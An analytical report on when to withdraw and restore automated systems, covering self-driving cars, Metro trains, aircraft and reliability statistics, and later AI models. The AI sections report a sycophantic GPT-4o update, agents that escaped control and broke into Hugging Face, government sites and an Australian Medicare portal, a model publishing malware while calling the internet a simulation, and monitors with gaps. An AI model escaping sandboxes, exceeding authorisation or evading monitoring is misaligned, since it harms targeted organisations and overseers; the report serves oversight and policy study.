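Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that doing no more harm overall than human drivers is necessary for self-driving cars but not enough. They also doubt that companies can measure overall harm well early on. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A new robotaxi may also be safer than the average car simply because it has automatic emergency braking, which a human driver in the same vehicle would have too. When deciding whether to withdraw automation, the fair comparison is with the driver and vehicle that would replace it.

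Their objection about shared faults is stronger. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company can reverse it. A power cut that knocks out traffic lights could confuse hundreds of cars at once. Human drivers are less likely to fail together. A regulator therefore has reason to act quickly when it can't rule out a shared fault, even if the fleet's average safety record so far is good.

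Automation can also shift risk to people who never chose to ride, even if it lowers total deaths. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of a car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians. The Metro faced a milder version of this problem because overrunning trains could hit track workers. But keeping automation off can endanger bystanders too, if human drivers hit more pedestrians.

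Koopman and Widen also warn that a narrow focus on net deaths could erode public trust in the industry. Kalra conceded something similar in 2017. She thought that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, so the right threshold probably lay somewhere between slightly safer than people and nearly perfect. The risk of losing public trust is a good reason not to rush, but a poor basis for deciding how long a particular withdrawal should last, because nobody can measure how much trust another month's delay would save, and the same argument could justify a delay of almost any length.

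### When a narrow limit is enough

A narrow limit exposes fewer people to the fallback and causes less disruption. It works better than a full stop when engineers know which conditions are dangerous, operators can recognise them in advance, and somebody can enforce the limit. EASA's ban on certain approaches in the 737 MAX met these requirements, since crews know which approach they are about to fly. The ATR's icing limits met them less well, because neither forecasters nor crews could always recognise the dangerous conditions. Waymo's freeway ban is easy to enforce, but it doesn't cover construction zones on city streets.

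Limiting automation can also leave enough of it running to study the fault. When the Washington commission refused in April 2025 to let ATO expand, it allowed ATO to keep running on the Red Line. Its chief executive, David Mayer, said the commission wanted to give Metro a chance to study and solve the overruns, according to Fox 5 DC's *Washington Metrorail Safety Commission raises concerns about automated trains, overruns*. This was reasonable because the fault mostly caused missed stops, but it would have been reckless if the fault had caused collisions.

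A full stop is better when the cause is unknown, the whole fleet may share it and another failure could kill many people. In March 2019 no restriction on routes or weather would have made the 737 MAX safe, because a vane could fail on any flight. A regulator may also need a full stop when it can't trust the operator's account of where the danger lies, as with Cruise.

A restriction, whether a narrow limit or a full stop, helps little if it applies to the wrong part of the system. After Fort Totten, the Metro withdrew ATO. It would have addressed the danger more directly by slowing every train, or by keeping trains farther apart until technicians had tested the track circuits. Either measure would also have lengthened journeys, so the Metro would have had to consider how many passengers might drive instead.

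## How much trouble-free running would prove a repair?

Whether to switch a repaired system back on depends on how often it will now fail. Running the system and counting failures can measure the rate of common failures, but measuring the rate of fatal ones usually takes more running than anyone can arrange.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each unit of exposure, such as a mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through a mile without a failure is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* clean miles in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean run is good evidence if a system with a failure rate of *p* would rarely have managed it. If "rarely" means at most one time in twenty, then

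(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives

*n* ≥ 3/*p*

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million miles takes about three million miles without a failure. For a failure rate of *p* per mile, the distance needed is about 3/*p* miles for 95% confidence, 4.6/*p* for 99% and 0.7/*p* for 50%. The 95% means that a system failing at exactly the rate *p* would, 19 times out of 20, fail at least once within 3/*p* miles. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

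*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this rule to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The requirement has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which means 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but winter rates tend to be lower than full-year rates. The requirement does change over longer periods, because as human drivers become safer, a machine has to run longer to show that it matches them. In 1994 the rate was 1.73, and 173 million miles would have been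 enough.

A single death during the trial greatly increases the number of miles required. If a fleet with the benchmark death rate would cause *m* deaths on average over the trial, the chance of no deaths is e⁻ᵐ and the chance of exactly one is *m*e⁻ᵐ. Their sum falls to 5% when *m* reaches 4.74, so a trial with one death has to cover 4.74/*p*, or 435 million miles at the 2013 rate. Two deaths raise the requirement to 578 million miles.

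The company also has to choose the length of the trial in advance. Suppose it plans to stop after 275 million miles without a death, but to continue to 435 million if one person dies. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers then gets two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Good systems would also often fail the zero-death test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still cause 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of being recognised as safer, which would take their hundred cars about 500 years.

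### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation sets a much harder target. Regulators want fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours from each critical system. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini did not think this excessive. Across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the target would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically, and each aircraft has many such systems.

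By the rule above, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Even if nothing had gone wrong in the 4,000 hours of Boeing tests that the FAA analysed for the 737 MAX, they could have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 1,300 hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli looked for ways around the problem and found none that worked. One idea was to run many copies at once. But at their target of one failure in 10 billion hours, which is ten times stricter, 10,000 copies would have to run for more than a century before a first failure could be expected.

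Another idea is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to an experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from a program one at a time. The trend predicted that the program would reach their target after 23 bugs had been removed, but the last of those would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so the ones that remain are rarer. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in tests of a command and control system, where the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

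A third idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never fail together. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, shared failures were much more common than independence would predict. Testing can easily miss shared failures. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably contain no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

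Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer updates an initial degree of belief as evidence comes in. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Anyone who believes after a 1,000-hour test that the system will typically run for a million hours without failing must have more or less believed it beforehand.

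The earlier belief may be justified, though, and this is the best objection to Kalra and Paddock, who base their calculation only on a car's mileage. A researcher who reworked their problem argues in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that anyone developing a vehicle would take many precautions, and that these should count. He adds that strong claims are still hard to prove, because so much depends on how confident one could justifiably be before the driving began.

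Computers have become much faster since 1993, and engineers can now simulate far more operation than they could ever observe. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this helps, but point out that engineers must then trust the simulator and whatever decides whether each result was correct. They also say they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect.

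### What a software change does to the record

The rule works only if *p* stays the same throughout the run, and a repair is meant to change it. Most repairs lower the failure rate, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad one can do. They thought the only way to be confident that a fix had introduced no new fault was to run the software for a long time afterwards. Strictly, then, the count goes back to zero with every update. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are about as many as Kalra and Paddock's test requires, but no single version of the software drove all of them.

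Starting again from zero is too strict if engineers can show that the new version is no worse than the old one, because the old record still limits how bad the new version can be. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises research of this kind on self-driving cars. It uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which an assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports and works out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

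Evidence from an old setting helps only up to a point. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving system that moves to a setting where 9% of situations are adverse, down from 14%. After 200 trouble-free scenarios in the new setting, the conservative confidence in the system is 0.844 if the assessor ignores the old record. Adding 1,000 trouble-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 0.899, and by then the gain is levelling off. More scenarios in the new setting would raise confidence further than more from the old one.

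A claim of "no worse" is easiest to believe when the change affects one part of the system, that part has few connections to the rest, and people will use the system as before. The Metro did not meet the last condition, because its trains returned to automatic operation at higher speeds than before. Earlier stops from lower speeds were weak evidence of how accurately the trains would stop from higher ones.

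### Why airliners are reliable anyway

If tests can't show that an airliner meets its reliability target, it is puzzling that airliners are about as reliable as regulators predict. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that the predictions come from the record of earlier aircraft, not really from tests. Regulators check that a new aircraft differs little from earlier ones and expect it to do about as well. Manufacturers improve the design by studying each crash. Both practices depend on designs staying much the same, because flying hours and lessons from earlier aircraft would not apply to a very different one.

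Downer does not think better tests could replace this experience, because nobody can be sure that a test resembles real service in every way that matters. Pressure tests on the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, did not reveal that stress was concentrating at the corners of its rectangular windows. Engineers learned this from two crashes in 1953 and 1954.

His main counterexample is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which departed from the standard design in almost every respect. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights. Concorde had no fatal crash from 1976 until July 2000. The number of crash-free flights needed to rule out a given crash rate is about three divided by that rate, so even 50,000 could not have ruled out one crash in 17,000 flights. After the crash near Paris, Concorde's record was at least ten times worse than that of ordinary jets.

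Slayton and Spinardi (2016), in *Radical innovation in scaling up*, challenge this picture by treating Boeing's composite-built 787 as a radical innovation. If they are right, regulators approved a large departure from earlier airliners, and stable design explains less than Downer claims. Downer answers that military aircraft had used composites for decades, and that engineers who call such a change radical only show how conservative the industry is. His first point is much better than his second, which would let him count almost any testimony about innovation as support for his theory. The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Spinardi and Slayton (2015), in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, also hold that long-range airliners have changed only incrementally in fifty years.

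Littlewood and Strigini raised a more serious difficulty in 1993, which is that gradual improvement builds confidence only if engineers understand how the parts affect each other. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part not designed for it. In some large software systems, fixes eventually became as likely to make things worse as better.

The 737 MAX was the latest version of an airliner with decades of service, and MCAS looked like a modest addition, yet it made the older aircraft's record a poor guide to the new one's safety. Downer's argument still gives a reason to prefer a small repair over a redesign, but someone has to establish that the repair's effects are small, and the number of lines of code changed isn't enough to show that.

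### What can take the place of counting

A repair is easier to test than a whole system because engineers know which failure they are trying to prevent. The rate of that failure is the rate at which a dangerous situation arises, multiplied by the chance that the system mishandles it. Ordinary running measures only this product, but engineers who have reproduced the cause can create the situation on purpose and measure the chance of mishandling directly.

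Suppose that collisions like the one in Cruise's accident happen once every 10 million miles, the upper end of the company's estimate, and that engineers stage 60 of them on a closed track without the car once dragging the dummy. They could then say with 95% confidence that the car would drag a person in less than 5% of such collisions, or less than once in 200 million miles. Showing the same thing on the road would take 600 million miles without a dragging.

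This works only if Cruise's estimate is right and the staged collisions are like real ones. The icing tanker tests recreated the ice that formed on the ATR, but not an airline crew's surprise when the ailerons moved. It also works only for a failure that somebody has reproduced. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL only suspected a switch, so it could not test a fix against the failure itself. It could do that once the physicist in Tyler was able to produce Malfunction 54 at will.

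Staged tests don't reveal faults that nobody has thought of. Engineers can guard against some of these with a design in which no single fault can cause the accident. Suppose a radiotherapy machine's software commands a dangerous dose once in 10,000 treatments, and a separate circuit fails to stop it once in 10,000 attempts. If the two fail independently, a patient receives an overdose once in 100 million treatments. Nobody could run the 300 million treatments needed to check that rate directly, but 30,000 trials of each part are feasible.

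The calculation depends on failures being independent, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment undermined for programs written to the same specification. A simple circuit is less likely than a second program to share the software's faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any plant that needed greater reliability had to have another safeguard.

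*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies the same idea to cars. A subsystem that only has to bring the car to a safe stop does not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods and have some justified confidence in it before road testing starts.

Because some uncertainty always remains, Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot projects, with rules that regulators plan from the start to revise as they learn more. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a formal version of this approach called *confidence bootstrapping*. The operator starts with little exposure, so an unsafe system can do only limited harm, and each trouble-free stage helps justify a larger one.

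An early stage will probably contain no fatal accident whether or not the repair worked, so the people running it have to watch precursors, which take much less exposure to measure. Two months without an injury would be enough to show that Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars injure people no more often than human drivers did in 2013, and one month without a crash would be enough to show that they crash no more often. But a precursor is informative only about accidents that share its causes. A perfect stopping record at stations would not have revealed that the track circuit at Fort Totten was failing to detect trains.

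### Forty overruns and twenty-five

Metro trains overrun stations often enough that ten days of running allow a comparison. WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive* reports 40 overruns in the first ten days of automatic driving on the Red Line and 25 over the same period on the Green and Yellow lines. Paul Smith, an engineer at the safety commission, credited part of the drop to lessons from the Red Line, including better control of human error.

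If both periods had the same number of automatic stops and the same underlying rate of overruns, each of the 65 overruns would have been equally likely to happen in either period. The Green and Yellow lines should then have had about 32 or 33, with a standard deviation of 4. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 25, in either direction, would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Someone who had predicted an improvement in advance could count only splits in that direction, which would happen about 4% of the time. The figures therefore suggest an improvement, but they are consistent with anything from a 62% fall in the rate to a slight rise.

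The assumption of equal exposure is doubtful. The periods covered different lines in different seasons, with different stations and timetables. The Metro also turns off automatic driving in bad weather, during single-tracking and near track work, so the number of automatic stops can vary a good deal from week to week. If the Green and Yellow lines made 30% fewer automatic stops, their expected share of the 65 overruns would be 27 even with no improvement. If they made more stops, the improvement was greater than it looks.

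Overruns also aren't independent. One badly placed coil or one confused operator can cause several, as the repeated overruns at Judiciary Square suggest. This clustering makes uneven splits more common, so the true chance of a split like this one is probably higher than 8%.

Comparing different periods on the Red Line avoids the differences between lines. The commission had counted 217 overruns in automatic mode there by 8 April 2025. If the 40 overruns in the first ten days were all in automatic mode, the remaining 177 happened over the next 15 weeks, or about 17 every ten days. At a constant rate, about 19 of the 217 would have happened in the first ten days. Random variation would almost never produce 40 instead, and the overruns would have to be severely clustered to explain the gap.

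The Red Line's stopping record therefore very probably improved, unless its trains made far fewer automatic stops after December. Winter weather could have reduced the number somewhat. The Metro counted 1,158,288 automatic stops through 3 June and could settle the question by breaking that total down by line and by week.

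## How have AI models been withdrawn and restored so far?

The Metro needed months of running to show that its trains were stopping more accurately, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took only a weekend in April 2025 to see that an update to its model was behaving badly. It began withdrawing the update on the Monday, without an order from any regulator. Most withdrawals of AI models since then have also been voluntary, with the company deciding when to stop and when to start again.

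### An update that flattered its users

Developers refine a language model partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes responses, *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (excessive flattery and agreement).

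OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version praised users too much, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acknowledged a possible danger to mental health but did not link the update to any death.

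OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also one of the new reward signals. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial, so adding more users would not have helped much.

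Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The company promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each release
- let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even when the user trials look good
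- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model first
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations

These promises applied to future updates. OpenAI did not bring back the withdrawn update in its original form, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company was testing new fixes while people used the earlier version. Software has an advantage here over trains and aircraft, because the fallback can be an exact copy of a version that millions of people were using a week earlier. But the copy also has the old version's faults, including any that nobody has noticed.

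### GPT-4o's return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT as a product decision, not in response to harm. Many users protested, including some who had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers could have it back. The company restored it because customers wanted it, and offered no new evidence that it was safe.

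Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide on 11 April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had encouraged his suicidal thinking and drawn him away from people who could have helped. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had repeatedly told him to seek help. In November, families and users filed seven more lawsuits in California, four of them over deaths by suicide.

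The conversations are evidence of what the chatbot wrote, and some of it may have been plainly wrong to write. It is much harder to establish that the chatbot's messages caused a death, because a person in distress may talk to a chatbot more as the distress gets worse. The complaints are allegations, and OpenAI's admission that one update was sycophantic does not prove them.

Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. If GPT-4o did contribute, the fault was in an earlier version, probably the one OpenAI restored at the end of April as the more balanced alternative.

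OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered what people liked about it. The lawsuits may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI did not give them as a reason, and the retirement was not a finding that the model was dangerous.

### Character.AI and its younger users

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, announced that it would withdraw open-ended chat, its main feature, only from users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for no more than two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower.

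Several families had sued by then. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother filed suit that October. The parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado sued in September 2025. The company cited questions from regulators and recent news reports when it announced the change, but no court or regulator had ordered it. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with several of the families, so no court decided in those cases whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

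Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for minors with other ways to use its characters, including Stories, interactive fiction in which they choose between paths. The company announced no test that open-ended chat would have to pass before minors could use it again, and it's not obvious what a good one would be. A trial with teenagers would expose them to the suspected danger, and a chatbot that behaves well in short tests may behave differently after months of conversation.

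The restriction depends on the company's ability to tell who is under 18. A teenager it mistakes for an adult can still use the whole function, much as Metro operators still had an automatic mode in their cabs after the Metro banned it. The gradual reduction was sensible because removing a companion overnight could itself distress some users, a harm of withdrawal that OpenAI had apparently underestimated in August.

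### What OpenAI paused in 2026

An AI *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Other incidents followed or came to light later. None of the incidents described here involved a death, but they led OpenAI to stop several kinds of work.

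| When | What OpenAI held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July, right after the Hugging Face attack | Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Resumed one by one under new controls; some needed further changes |
| Between July and mid-August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
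| By 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on that date |
| 7 August | Internal work on a new model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security rules | Some work resumed; OpenAI released the model on 3 September |
| Late September | Training of the most advanced models | Resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back because it "didn't quite meet the bar" |

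Most of these pauses fit the definition of a withdrawal only loosely, because they affected training and research while customers kept the models they were already using. The last one doesn't fit at all, since OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

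### How the July pause ended

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the controls the company began to require after July. Code written by a model had to run in stronger isolation from other systems. OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that breaking into one part would not, by itself, let a model reach the internet. The Therac-25's independent shutdown similarly guarded against a single failure being enough to cause harm.

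OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that review the model's actions and reasoning. An alert about a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, so a pause does not require proof that something went wrong. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers.

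The statement lists what OpenAI required but gives almost no results. It omits how often an agent tried to get out under the new controls and how many attempts the monitors missed. An outsider can see that the safeguards address the right problem, but not how well they work.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed development of Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, because tests could not rule out that it had reached "Critical", the company's highest category of hacking ability. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level. OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations and kept the most advanced hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to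 the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). These restrictions are operating limitations, like the ATR's limit on autopilot use in severe icing.

Before the release, OpenAI reported that it had tested its safeguards retrospectively. It believed that the protections on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and it had added stronger ones for Astra. Like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, this test covered only a known failure. Another safeguard is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of Astra had found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour.

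### Six days in September

OpenAI paused training again on about 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause more directly to a research model that had used a configuration error that month to gain limited internet access.

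During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, the company fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October, after about six days. OpenAI also barred internet access during training of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had also resumed internal use of those models.

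The break-out exercise was a proper test because it could fail, and it did fail. But finding and fixing some flaws does not show how many remain, as Leveson and Turner argued about the Therac-25. The ban on internet access is more reassuring, since it should limit the damage from flaws the agents missed. The ban still depends on OpenAI setting up its systems correctly, and the September incident began with a configuration error.

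OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so nobody outside the company could object in time. The day before the announcement, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. These flaws were separate from the ones found during the pause. An outside check of the repairs would have been a reasonable condition for resuming. The FDA asked AECL for something similar in 1987, an independent safety analysis.

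### The Medicare breach

Documents released by the Australian parliament show that a company can learn of a reason to pause an AI system long after the incident itself. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the public models' usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed the agency responsible at an address meant for tips from the public, and staff found the message the next day.

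Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave a different date for the breach, 18 July, in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The documents are probably more reliable because they include the correspondence itself. On either date, OpenAI took more than seven weeks to notify the government. Albanese called the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

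The portal went offline, and the government moved its data to more secure systems. Neither account mentions OpenAI pausing anything specifically in response to this breach. The general restrictions that began in July may have covered the agent, but they came after the breach and for another reason. OpenAI's 18 August statement explaining its slower pace of development did not mention the Medicare breach, although the security team had recorded it by then. Outsiders can't judge whether a pause ended too soon unless they know about the incidents that came before it.

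### Who can order a withdrawal

Unlike California's self-driving cars, AI models generally need no permit in Europe or the United States, so authorities have to rely on other powers.

The European Commission has the broadest of these powers. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets it ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these requests, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

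Article 93 contains no test for lifting a restriction. Its closest provision is a kind of settlement, in which a provider offers commitments to reduce a serious risk during talks with the Commission, and the Commission can then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This resembles the corrective action plans that the FDA negotiated with AECL, but it is mainly a way to avoid a restriction. Article 93 may not cover the kind of work that OpenAI paused, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It is debatable how far that exclusion covers an unreleased agent that breaks into somebody else's computers.

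Data protection law has already led to one AI service being withdrawn and restored, in a case that involved no deaths. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority's concerns included a data leak, the legal basis for training on personal data, and the lack of any age check. On 11 April it published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month, such as a clearer privacy notice and a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, with some work on age verification still to come. The return was quick partly because the conditions were specific and easy to inspect, whereas a regulator can't check a model's behaviour in a few minutes as it can a privacy notice.

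American state laws focus on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no agency the power to withdraw a model, so it has no procedure for restoring one.

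California's definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune in early September that US transparency laws would not cover the agent incidents known by then. The Medicare breach, which became public later that month, injured nobody, so the definition probably excludes it too.

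New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban. A second California law, on companion chatbots, lets people harmed by a violation ask a court for an injunction, which could restrict a service like Character.AI. The court would also decide when to lift the injunction.

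In September 2026 two members of Congress introduced the first federal bill to pause AI development, which Semafor described as largely symbolic.

### What the companies have promised

Companies' own rules have governed most pauses so far. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the Critical level. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Astra's slowdown followed from this framework. But the people who decide whether the safeguards are good enough also bear the commercial cost of waiting, and no outside body has to agree, whereas in Washington the safety commission had to.

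The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Even so, the standard for resuming work can fall because of a competitor's release, whether or not the work has become safer.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once had the clearer rule. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outran its safety measures, until the required measures were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Time reported that the new policy committed Anthropic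 to a delay in narrower circumstances, when its leaders both believed it was ahead in the AI race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

Kaplan is comparing automation with its fallback. If one company stops, its customers can move to another company's model, which may be no safer. That is a reasonable objection to stopping all development for a long time. It is much weaker when a company has found a specific fault in its own systems, because a competitor's carelessness does not make that fault less dangerous. OpenAI's pause in September lasted six days, and a company can usually pause for that long without losing its place in the market.

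## Which of these kinds of evidence could be had for an AI model?

OpenAI ended its September pause largely on the basis of its own tests. Regulators in the older cases collectively asked for more: a cause that could be reproduced, a repair that removes the fault, a barrier that still works if the repair fails, tests in the conditions where the failure occurred, a return in stages, and a reviewer with access to all the data. An AI developer can supply some of this evidence more easily than Boeing could, but can hardly supply other parts at all.

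### Rerunning the accident

People investigating an AI model can restore the record up to the moment before a failure, change one detail, and let the model continue. Doing this repeatedly is close to sending the same crew into the same ice a hundred times, which no accident investigator can do.

Anthropic used this method in September 2026 to study incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. No one died; the harm was to computers and data. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In the reruns, a reminder of which systems the exercise covered stopped the model 90% of the time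 when it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own steps came in between.

It was harder to explain why training had produced a model like this. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, which are billions of numbers, together, so investigators usually have no single faulty part, like a miscalibrated vane, to look for. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause for Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

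Developers can sometimes trace a model's behavior to its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a harmless habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal, which the company then removed. The cause was probably easier to find because mentions of goblins are easy to count.

### Repairs that change other things

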